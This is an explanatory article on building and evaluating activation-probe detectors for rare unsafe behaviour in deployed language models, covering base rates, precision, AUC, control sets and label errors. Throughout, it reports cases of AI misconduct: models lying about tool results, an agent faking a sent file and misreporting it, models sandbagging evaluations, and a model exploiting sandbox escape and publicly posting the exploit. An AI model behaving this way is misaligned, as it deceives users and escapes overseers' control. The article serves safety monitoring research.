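# Detecting rare unsafe behaviour in deployed AI models from internal signals

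## What is being detected, and why rarity matters

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer hundreds of millions of people language models, which are AI systems that read and write text. Almost all of the conversations are harmless. In a very small share, the model does something its developer wants to prevent, such as helping with an attack, deceiving the person it is working for, or acting outside its permission. Developers search for these cases with detectors, which give each conversation a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a chosen threshold. Some detectors read the text of the conversation. Others read internal signals, which are numbers the model computes while it produces the text. Anthropic and Google both run detectors that read internal signals on their models.

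The task is hard because harmful cases are rare. A detector can sort a laboratory test set almost perfectly and still raise about a hundred false alarms for each true one on real traffic. This can happen even when nothing is wrong with the detector or the test.

### Harmful states

A harmful case, or positive, is a conversation, response or agent run (a task that a model carries out by itself with tools such as a browser) in which the unsafe behaviour actually occurs. A control case, or negative, is one without it.

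Assistance with an attack is the most familiar kind of harm. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built detectors for requests that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash help with a cyberattack. They chose this domain partly because it is difficult, as malicious requests look very much like the everyday questions of people who defend computer systems. These defenders' questions are hard controls, which are control cases that closely resemble harmful ones. The detectors classify the user's prompt, so a malicious request counts as positive even if the model would have refused it. A detector of harmful replies would count the same refused request as negative, so developers have to decide which to detect before they count anything.

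Deception of the user can be harder to spot from the text, because a reader who sees only the final answer may find nothing odd in it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked several forms of it in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Their "lying about tools" category covers replies that misstate or invent a tool's result. "Fabricated facts" covers claims that the model presents as true although its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, indicates otherwise. They also describe "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search.

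A model can also exceed its permissions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the safety document for that model, describes a test in which the model found a way to gain broad internet access from a system meant to reach only a few services. It notified the researcher, as requested, and then posted details of the exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. In a separate risk report, Anthropic described a willingness to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks.

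Each of these kinds of harm depends on the particular run of the model as well as the prompt. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer thousands of times and then an unsafe one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found queries for which harmful outputs appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. A tester who tries such a query once will almost certainly record it as safe, but the unsafe answer will turn up across the billions of queries that language models receive every day.

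### Activations, probes and their cost

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, the model uses a token's vector and those of earlier tokens to compute an adjustment, which it adds to that token's vector. The values at each layer are called activations. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Partway through the stack, the vectors carry much information about the passage as a whole, such as its subject or the apparent purpose of a request.

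A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. In its simplest form it multiplies each number in an activation vector x by a learned weight, adds up the products together with a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)):

score = σ(w · x + b)

For example, if an activation had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the weights were (1, 0.5, −2) with b = 0, the sum would be 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 and the score about 0.62. That is below the threshold of 0.9, so there would be no alarm. To train the probe, a developer runs the language model over labelled cases, stores the activations, and adjusts only the probe's weights until harmful cases tend to score high and control cases low.

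Reading these signals takes little extra computation because the model has already produced them. A simple probe on a vector of 5,000 numbers needs about 5,000 multiplications per token, while a model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 100 billion. Kramár and colleagues point out that having a second language model read every conversation could double the cost if it is as capable as the first. Their best probes performed about as well as prompted Gemini classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. This saving applies to running a probe, but training on long documents made their training more than ten times as expensive. Running a probe also requires access to the model's activations, which companies do not normally give to outsiders.

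Engineers use "layered" to describe both signals taken from several layers of the network and detectors arranged in successive stages. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used both in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They joined activations from several layers into one long vector for a probe to read. They also built a cascade, in which a detector that uses little compute screens everything and one that uses more examines only what the first passes on. In one version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. The two methods are independent, and a cascade may well use a probe that reads a single layer.

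### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

An alarm on a harmful case is a true positive, and an alarm on a control case is a false positive, or false alarm. No alarm on a harmful case is a false negative, or missed case, and no alarm on a control case is a true negative.

Suppose that a service handles one million conversations a day, that 100 of them are harmful, and that its detector raises at most one alarm per conversation. The detector catches 95% of the harmful conversations and stays silent on 99% of the others. One day's traffic then divides like this:

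| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Control cases | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm: 95/100, or 95%. Machine-learning papers mostly use the words recall or true-positive rate.
- Specificity is the share of control cases that raise no alarm: 989,901/999,900, or 99%.
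- The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of control cases that do raise one. It equals one minus the specificity, here 1%.
- Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of harmful cases in the whole population: 100 in a million, or 0.01%.
- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that are harmful cases: 95/10,094, or 0.94%.

Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from a single row of the table, so they don't depend on how many cases the other row holds. Precision is calculated from a column, which combines cases from both rows. When one row holds ten thousand times as many cases as the other, the larger row mostly determines precision.

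Bayes' rule gives the same result without the table. It converts the chance of an alarm given harm, which a test can measure, into the chance of harm given an alarm, which is what the person reading the alarm wants to know:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

= (0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999)

= 0.000095 / 0.010094 ≈ 0.0094

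Before an alarm, the odds that a conversation is harmful are 1 to 9,999. An alarm is 95 times as likely on a harmful case as on a control case, so it raises the odds to 95 to 9,999. That is a large gain in information, but harmful conversations are so rare that more than 99 in 100 alarms are still false. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing one day's alarms would take about 105 people a full eight-hour shift.

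On a typical test set of 500 harmful and 500 control cases, the same detector raises 475 true alarms and 5 false ones, so its precision is 475/480, or 99%. Its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. Precision is higher only because half the test cases are harmful, compared with one in 10,000 in the traffic. A footnote in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to screening for a disease that one person in 10,000 has, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

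A detector that caught all 100 harmful conversations at the same false-alarm rate would still have a precision of only 0.99%. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01%, while keeping sensitivity at 95%, would raise precision to 49%. There would be about 100 false alarms a day and 95 true ones.

### AUC, a measure of ranking

All of these figures except prevalence depend on the threshold. AUC is independent of the threshold and gives the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen control case, with ties counting as half.

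Suppose a detector scores two harmful cases at 0.9 and 0.6, and three controls at 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Pairing each harmful case with each control gives six pairs. The harmful case at 0.9 scores higher than all three controls, and the one at 0.6 scores higher than two of them. That makes five pairs out of six, an AUC of 0.83. If the second harmful case had scored 0.7, its tie with the top control would have counted as half, and the AUC would have been 5.5/6, or 0.92.

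AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold is lowered. In the example, a threshold of 0.8 gives a sensitivity of 50% with no false alarms, and a threshold of 0.5 gives a sensitivity of 100% with a false alarm on one control in three. The area under this stepped curve is again 5/6. A perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and random scores would give 0.5.

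The AUC calculation does not use prevalence. If we replace each of the three controls with a thousand copies, the AUC stays at 0.83, because the harmful case still scores higher in the same share of pairs. But precision at the 0.5 threshold drops from two in three to two in 1,002. Evaluators who want a threshold-free measure that responds to rarity can use AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity. In this example, AUPRC calculated in the usual stepwise way falls from 0.83 to 0.50.

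### How often harmful conversations occur

Whether one in 10,000 is a realistic prevalence depends on the behaviour, and developers have now published counts for several. Williams and colleagues studied about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking from two weeks in March 2026. They used another model, GPT-5 Thinking, to grade the last assistant turn (one reply by the model) in each conversation against 20 categories of misbehaviour. Per 100,000 turns, they found 206.8 cases of lying about tools, 15.9 of "violent wrongdoing" (compliance with requests that involve violent harm or related crime), and 11.4 of non-violent wrongdoing. The last two rates are close to the running example's 10 per 100,000, though a long conversation has many turns and so more chances to go wrong.

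These numbers come only from conversations with people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic, the coding product Codex and any conversation with a file attached. Some of the excluded traffic is agentic, where one would expect models to exceed their permissions most often.

The grader is also a detector, so when the target is rare, false positives can make up much of what it reports. If it wrongly flagged one harmless turn in 10,000, it would report about 10 cases of non-violent wrongdoing per 100,000 turns in traffic that contained none, which is close to the measured rate of 11.4. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated earlier, and they caution that the measurements may be imperfect. The rates for the rarest categories are best read as orders of magnitude, while an error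 of that size would matter much less for a rate such as 206.8.

Prevalence also changes between models. The rate of lying about tools rose from 65 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 to 206.8 with GPT-5.4, while the rate of non-violent wrongdoing fell from 31.0 with GPT-5 to 11.4 with GPT-5.4. The same detector, with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, would have had a precision of 6% at the lower rate of lying about tools and 16% at the higher rate.

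Developers can estimate such rates before a release. For its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI took recent conversations with the previous model, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and graded the results. It estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000. After release, Williams and colleagues measured 63.4 per 100,000. On OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts, the same model failed in 21% of harassment cases, more than 300 times its rate in traffic. OpenAI warns that error rates on those prompts should not be taken as rates in ordinary use.

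Other published figures describe the state of the user rather than misconduct by the model, which may well give a good answer. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figures were higher when counted by user. Of the users active in a given week, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The apparent prevalence can therefore change several times over depending on the alarm unit, which is the item, such as a message or a user, for which a detector counts one alarm.

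*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Anthropic, which runs Claude.ai, says the sample came from one week in December 2025. It reports that the most common severe form, the potential to distort the user's view of reality, occurred in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations. About 1 in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. The researchers mostly counted potential harm because they could seldom tell from a transcript what the user went on to believe or do.

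A broad definition can make a behaviour look common. AEI, a Washington think tank, cites OpenAI's GPT-5 system card as reporting that a monitor reading the chain of thought found deceptive reasoning in about 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses, ten times the later rate for lying about tools alone. The monitor had a precision of 81% and a recall of 84%. If OpenAI measured that precision on the same responses, the false-alarm rate was about 0.4%. A monitor with the same recall and false-alarm rate would have a precision of only about 2% for a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 responses.

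The next table applies the running example's detector to the published rates, assuming the detector raises alarms on the same unit the developer counted.

| Counted behaviour or state | Source | Unit | Rate per 100,000 | Precision at 95% sensitivity, 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | Williams and colleagues | Assistant turn | 206.8 | 16% |
| Severe potential for reality distortion | Anthropic | Conversation | about 77 | 7% |
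| Signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | OpenAI | Message | 50 | 5% |
| Violent wrongdoing | Williams and colleagues | Assistant turn | 15.9 | 1.5% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | Williams and colleagues | Assistant turn | 11.4 | 1.1% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | OpenAI | Message | 10 | 0.9% |
| Unsafe assistance with self-harm | Williams and colleagues | Assistant turn | 3.7 | 0.4% |
| Actions the model appeared to recognise as disallowed | *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* | Interaction in internal testing | under 1 | under 0.1% |

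The last row comes from Anthropic's own testing of earlier versions of the model and says little about public traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues' finished system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic. This alarm rate includes false alarms and omits missed cases, so it doesn't measure the prevalence of harmful conversations. It shows that a working system can have a false-alarm rate far below the 1% in the running example. If the detector in that example had a false-alarm rate of 0.05% and everything else were unchanged, it would raise about 500 false alarms a day alongside its 95 true ones, for a precision of 16%.

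## Assembling harmful cases and control cases

The 95% sensitivity and 1% false-alarm rate in the running example were assumptions. In practice, a developer has to measure both by running the detector on cases already labelled as harmful or harmless. The results depend heavily on how the developer defined, collected and labelled those cases.

### Defining a case

A case definition states what must be present before a labeller marks a case as harmful. It works if two people who label the same cases separately reach the same answers. When harmful cases are rare, raw agreement is a poor test of whether the definition works. Two labellers who each marked a random 1% of cases as harmful would agree on 98% of all cases, because both would call nearly everything harmless. A more informative measure is how often they agree on the cases that at least one of them marked as harmful.

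A definition that consists only of the word "deceptive" will probably fail this test. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in another to achieve some outcome. To apply this, a labeller has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve, and a transcript is often not enough to determine either. In one prompt from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model plays a secret service agent who knows of an incident at a secure facility, and the President asks whether the documents there are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, in the style of a novel, with descriptions of its own posture and voice. Under MASK's rules, this reply is dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that it is deception, since a novelist who writes a lying character isn't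 trying to fool the reader. They also told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to get it to stop claiming to be Qwen. They suspect that the prompt had changed what the model believed, in which case the claim was honest.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by leaving intent out of the definition. It looks for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. It accepts three kinds of evidence about belief: the conversation contains clear evidence, such as a tool result; the model gives the true answer when the researchers remove a pressure to lie; or the model could not have done well in training without learning the fact. When the evidence is in the conversation, a labeller needs only the transcript. The definition excludes true but misleading statements.

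*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's reports with the log of what it saw and did, without considering its intent. It counts a report as deceptive if the report materially misleads the user by contradicting the log, omitting a known problem or describing one evasively. In one task, the agent had to return a cabinet and forward the return-label email to a friend, but the attached label was unreadable. One agent told the user this, so its run is a control case even though the task failed. Another created a text file, gave it the label's file name, sent it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent received the higher task-completion score.

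A definition of lying about tool results might therefore read: "The assistant states a tool result that an earlier log entry contradicts, and does not correct it in the same message." Two people with the same log could apply it without judging the model's motives.

Narrow definitions can also improve detection. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, a 2026 comparison of 2,000 probes, found that probes matched to a particular type of deception raised AUC by 0.108 on average. On one set of lies about known facts, AUC rose from 0.374, worse than random scoring, to a still modest 0.697.

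### Choosing the alarm unit

The definition also has to specify what counts as one case. The natural unit is whatever someone acts on after an alarm: a message if the system blocks replies, a conversation if a reviewer reads the whole transcript, or a user if the company suspends accounts.

Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate should use the same unit, but published results sometimes use different ones. Zhang and colleagues built a probe for false claims and set its threshold so that 1% of harmless turns raised an alarm. The probe caught 7 of 37 runs that contained false claims. The false-alarm rate is therefore per turn, while the sensitivity is per run, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently, about 15% of harmless 16-turn runs would contain at least one (1 − 0.99^16). False alarms probably cluster within runs, which would lower that share, but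 the per-run rate should still be well above 1%.

Hollinsworth and colleagues treat each step of an agent's run as a separate case, consisting of some reasoning, a tool call and its result. A language model judge marks the first step in which the agent pursues a hidden side task. That step and all later ones are positives, while earlier steps and all steps of honest runs are controls. A monitor that stops runs needs only one alarm per run, soon after the first harmful step, so the share of positive steps that raise an alarm doesn't give the share of runs it would stop.

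### Where harmful cases come from

Real traffic supplies the most representative cases, but at a prevalence of one in 10,000, someone would have to read about five million conversations to find 500. Developers usually narrow the search with keywords or an existing detector. The resulting set omits whatever the search missed, so a new detector that misses the same kinds of cases will seem more sensitive than it is. Smith and colleagues add that behaviour in real use can be harder to label than behaviour in a constructed test, because it has more possible explanations.

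Red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, can produce cases much faster. Kramár and colleagues automated part of this work by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite known cyberattack requests as stories. A rewrite can lose the malicious content, so they used an automatic rater to check that the model's reply was harmful. Their selected probe missed 8.6% of plainly worded attacks and 42% of those rewritten as stories. A single pooled sensitivity would depend mostly on the proportion of each in the test set, so a developer should report sensitivity separately for each source.

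Synthetic cases are easy to produce, and researchers can control how the two classes differ. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts. About three-quarters of these extend existing datasets by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply. Honest and dishonest first answers each appear with both honest and dishonest replies, so a probe can't simply learn that "yes" means a lie. The researchers also balanced the labels and controlled for length and number of messages.

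Most of these responses were off-policy, meaning that they did not come from the models the researchers later probed. They could be poor training data if a model's internal representation of a lie depends on whether the model is reading or producing it. To test this, Hollinsworth and colleagues applied their probes to agents in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated tasks. Their best AUC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agents' actions. This is good evidence that off-policy responses can be used to train a useful probe. It is weaker evidence about spontaneous misconduct, because the researchers had instructed the agents to pursue hidden tasks.

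Zhang and colleagues replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on GLM's activations. The probes' AUC of 0.979 for false claims shows that GLM's activations carry information about whether the text it reads is deceptive, though this doesn't establish what Gemini's activations contained when Gemini wrote that text.

Researchers also train models to misbehave, called model organisms. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of these models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A model trained to deny something may have come to believe the denial, or may repeat it as a reflex. The team trained 13 new organisms and tested some for the hidden belief in unfamiliar tasks. For example, a model that secretly believes its user is a woman should use the feminine "allée"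 when translating her "I went" into French. The model assumed the expected gender in 60% of such tests with one base model and 78% with another.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on eight model organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five, but only 0.63 on a model trained to underperform at mathematics. They argue that this model may not have believed it had the hidden goal, and report that AUC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. That explanation is plausible, but such results are hard to interpret. The evidence for a label has to be independent of the probe, because if researchers could change a label whenever it conflicted with the probe's output, the probe would never fail a test.

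### Three kinds of control

Unrelated ordinary traffic is the easiest control to collect. It makes up most of what a deployed detector processes, so it is needed to estimate the number of false alarms per day. The sample should come from the service where the detector will run. *CyberCane* (2026) describes text-based phishing detectors whose thresholds were set for a 1% false-alarm rate on older email collections. On a newer collection, these detectors flagged 20 to 23% of legitimate messages.

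Controls from the same setting as the harmful cases show whether the detector responds to the behaviour or only to the topic. Zhang and colleagues pair each of their 477 pressured tasks with a version that has no pressure to mislead. They still label each run by its own log, since an agent may report honestly under pressure or mislead without it. Honest runs under pressure are especially useful because the pressure is present and only the deception is missing. Similarly, Cooney and colleagues ask a model that hides its belief about the user's gender whether it knows the user's age, which it can truthfully deny knowing.

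Hard controls resemble harmful cases even more closely. For the Gemini probes, cybersecurity experts collected harmless questions, such as how attackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach. The selected probe raised false alarms on 6.7% of these hard controls, compared with 0.7% of ordinary prompts. The gap can be far larger for other detectors. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested text-based detectors of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model will read. One detector raised false alarms on 92% of harmless inputs that imitated the opening of an authoritative instruction.

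The mix of controls affects the headline figures. Suppose a detector raises alarms on 0.1% of unrelated conversations and 10% of hard controls, and its AUC is 0.999 against the unrelated conversations and 0.85 against the hard controls. AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one harmful case and one control, in which the detector scores the harmful case higher. Its value for a mixed set is therefore the average of the two AUCs, weighted by the number of controls of each kind.

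| Controls in the test set | Specificity | False-alarm rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unrelated | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.999 |
| 900 unrelated, 100 hard | 98.9% | 1.1% | 0.984 |
| 1,000 hard | 90% | 10% | 0.85 |

The detector is the same in every row. A developer could raise its AUC from 0.85 to 0.984 just by adding 900 easy controls for every 100 hard ones.

A test set made only of hard controls would overstate the workload from false alarms. Suppose 1% of a million daily conversations were hard controls and produced 1,000 false alarms, while the other 99% produced 990. The overall false-alarm rate would be about 0.2%, compared with 10% for the hard controls alone. Developers should measure the rate for each kind of control separately and weight it by that kind's share of traffic.

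### Spectrum bias in medical tests

Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* (Ransohoff and Feinstein, 1978) examines why many diagnostic tests that looked excellent at first later proved nearly worthless. One reason was that the early studies included too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. One example was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, which doctors had hoped would reveal bowel cancer.

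The bias is strongest in case-control studies, in which researchers recruit people with a confirmed disease separately from people without it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the patients in such studies as "the sickest of the sick" and the controls as "the healthiest of the healthy". Advanced disease is easier to detect, which inflates sensitivity. Healthy volunteers rarely have other illnesses that could trigger the test, which inflates specificity. Both effects widen the gap between the two groups' scores and so raise AUC. Testing a detector on blatant attack requests and everyday chat inflates its results in the same way.

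Milder cases are harder to detect in many fields. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes a laboratory experiment in which police examiners judged whether people had taken drugs. The examiners were less accurate at lower doses for every drug tested at more than one dose.

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, measured the effect across 184 studies. Case-control designs overestimated the diagnostic odds ratio about threefold. This ratio is the odds of a positive result in a sick person divided by the odds in a healthy one. In the running example, the odds of an alarm are 95 to 5 for a harmful case and 1 to 99 for a control, so the ratio is 19 × 99, or 1,881. If the true ratio were a third of that and sensitivity stayed at 95%, the false-alarm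 rate would rise from 1% to 2.9%. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, precision would drop from 0.94% to 0.32%.

The size of the bias varies. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a review of a genetic test, found no material change in accuracy after excluding four studies with separate control groups. But only five studies remained, and the 95% interval for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%, so the comparison could have missed a sizeable effect.

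When a condition is rare, a case-control study may be the only practical way to evaluate a test for it. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, used this design for hearing tests at school entry because so few children had a hearing loss. Such a study can estimate sensitivity and specificity, but it can't measure precision directly. Developers of detectors for rare behaviour face the same limits on study design and on measuring precision.

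### Controls in a deception-probe study

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) used two of these kinds of control for different measurements. The study trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

They compared a training set that contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive and another that consisted of responses to simple role-playing scenarios. Cooney and colleagues, who replicated the work with the contrasting instructions, describe the procedure. They combined the instructions with prewritten factual statements, cut the last five words of each statement, and trained the probe on the activations of the last five remaining tokens. To score a new message, they averaged the probe's output over all of its tokens, excluding any written reasoning.

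Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested whether the probes worked in more realistic settings. In one, the model plays a trading assistant that receives an illegal tip. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information, and the model can admit or conceal this. In another, the model deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations. The probe separated honest from deceptive responses with AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999. It caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses at a threshold that gave a 1% false-alarm rate on chat unrelated to deception.

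The AUCs compare deceptive responses with honest ones, but the 1% false-alarm rate comes from much easier controls. An honest answer to the manager's question involves the same topic of insider trading and the same temptation to lie as a deceptive one, so it may well score higher than a recipe or a travel tip. Suppose the scores of honest and deceptive responses followed two bell curves of equal width, with an AUC of 0.96. A threshold that caught 95% of the deceptive responses would raise false alarms on about 20% of the honest ones. The same threshold could still have a false-alarm rate of 1% on unrelated chat.

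Cooney and colleagues also found a discrepancy in the original team's released code for setting the threshold. After they corrected it, sensitivity at 1% false alarms fell to 73.2%. This kind of error doesn't affect AUC.

The replicated probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on Cooney and colleagues' own model organisms, barely above the chance level of 0.5. AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still scored some lies higher than honest answers, but a threshold set on unrelated chat barely separated the two.

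The trading scenario also may not involve deception at all. Smith and colleagues point out that the model is instructed to play a trading assistant, so it may be acting a part without trying to mislead anyone real. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (Chughtai worked on both papers) considered probes promising for future monitoring, but judged their performance insufficient as a robust defence against deception.

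### Splitting the data

A developer needs separate cases for training the probe, setting its threshold and testing it. The same request or task must not appear in more than one of these sets, even in a different version. Otherwise the probe can do well by recognising a familiar request.

Random splitting doesn't prevent this. Suppose a dataset contains four versions of every request, and the developer randomly assigns 80% of cases to training. The chance that at least one of the other three versions of a test case is in the training set is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%. Splitting the original requests before creating the variants avoids the problem. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, for instance, all variants of one of the 257 source tasks should go in the same split, along with their pressure-free counterparts.

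Kramár and colleagues shared no prompts between their training, validation and test sets. They also took ordinary traffic for training from one Google product and traffic for validation and testing from another. Cooney and colleagues used different trivia questions and different instructions to lie for tuning and for testing, so a detector could not benefit from having already seen an instruction's wording.

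The test set also needs writing styles that are absent from the training set. Kumar (2026) found in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* that probes with AUCs above 0.96 on clean benchmarks became unreliable when the style of the text changed. After training on several styles, the probes reached average AUCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not seen. A test set in the same style as the training set would have shown neither the weakness nor the improvement.

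Where possible, each source should supply both harmful and control cases. If every harmful case comes from red-teamers and every control from ordinary traffic, a probe can separate them by the red-teamers' phrasing. Splitting the data into training and test sets by request won't expose this, because the same phrasing habits appear in both sets.

### Errors in the labels

If 0.1% of the cases labelled as controls are really harmful, a perfect detector will raise alarms on exactly those controls, so its measured false-alarm rate will be 0.1% although its true rate is zero. Someone who used the measured rate to estimate performance on a million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, would expect about 1,000 false alarms a day and a precision of 9%, when the real precision would be 100%.

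For an imperfect detector, let f be the true false-alarm rate, s the sensitivity to the mislabelled cases, and e the share of controls that are really harmful:

measured false-alarm rate = f × (1 − e) + s × e

Suppose a detector flags 95% of harmful cases and 0.01% of harmless ones. If 0.1% of the control cases are actually harmful, the measured false positive rate is about 0.105%, ten times the true rate. If the true rate were 1%, the same label errors would raise the measured rate only to 1.09%, so detectors with lower false positive rates need controls with fewer label errors.

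If a developer treats all unlabelled traffic as controls, any harmful cases in it are mislabelled, and correct detections of them count as false alarms. Even a perfect detector would then show a false-alarm rate of 0.01% for a behaviour with a prevalence of one in 10,000, and about 0.2% for lying about tools, which OpenAI's researchers measured at 206.8 cases per 100,000 turns.

Careful labelling may still leave too many errors to measure very low false-alarm rates. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimated that 0.74% of their labels were wrong, using another model's judgments as the reference. If the same share of controls were mislabelled, a perfect detector would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 0.74%. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a language model's labels for hate speech differed from the original human labels in 13.6% of cases.

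The source of the labels can also hide a detector's failures. Smith and colleagues warn that if labellers rely on a model's written reasoning, they will mark deception as harmless whenever the reasoning doesn't mention it. A detector that responds only to deception mentioned in the reasoning would then look perfect, because the cases it misses would count as controls.

Some cases will remain unclear, and forcing them into either class adds errors. Zhang and colleagues keep them separate. For GPT-6 Astra, their judge reached a decision on 405 of 477 runs and found 7 deceptive. The other 72 runs include uncertain verdicts and technical failures. Even if every decision was correct, the true rate of deception could be anywhere from 1.5% to 16.6%, depending on how many of those 72 runs were deceptive.

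The quickest way to find mislabelled controls is to reread those that raised an alarm. With 100,000 controls and a measured false-alarm rate of 0.1%, there would be about 100 to reread. The people who reread them shouldn't see the detector's scores, because Ransohoff and Feinstein identified knowing the test result when making a diagnosis as a second source of inflated accuracy. They should also reread a random sample of controls that raised no alarm, mixed in with the others. Correcting only the alarms would remove errors that count against the detector but leave the harmful cases it missed labelled as controls.

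## Reading signals from a model's layers

Once the cases have labels, a developer has to decide what the detector should read. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation vector computes about 131,000 numbers per token, or 131 million for a conversation of 1,000 tokens. The detector has to reduce these to a single score for the conversation, and most detectors do this by scoring each token from one or more layers, then pooling the token scores.

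### Signals and how to compute them

The simplest signal is the activation vector at one layer. A linear probe applies the weighted sum described earlier to each token:

z_t = w · x_t + b

Here x_t is the vector for token t at the chosen layer, and z_t is the logit, which the sigmoid function turns into a score. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a logit of 3 gives 0.95. Some probes replace the weighted sum with a small neural network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which can also respond to combinations, such as security vocabulary together with a named victim.

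A probe can read a layer at several points. Each layer makes two additions to a token's vector. An attention step adds information from earlier tokens, and then an MLP step processes each token separately. Most probes read the running total, called the residual stream. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports consistently better results from the attention or MLP additions than from the residual stream when detecting requests about chemical and biological weapons. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an audit covering 20 domains, found no clear difference. Testing all three options takes little compute.

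A probe can also read several layers joined into one long vector. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe on all layers beat probes on fewer. In Qwen2.5-7B, reading every layer instead of one raises the number of probe weights from 3,584 to 100,352, and training more weights usually requires more labels. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) compared a one-layer probe on the last token with an all-layer probe that scores every token. The one-layer probe needed fewer labels to come close to its own best performance, but the all-layer probe overtook it when labels were plentiful.

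Another option is to train a separate classifier at each layer and use its output as the signal. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, did this to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. With e_l as the activation at layer l, the classifiers produce a vector of layer-wise safety scores:

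S = [C_1(e_1), C_2(e_2), …, C_L(e_L)], where C_l(e_l) = σ(w_l · e_l + b_l)

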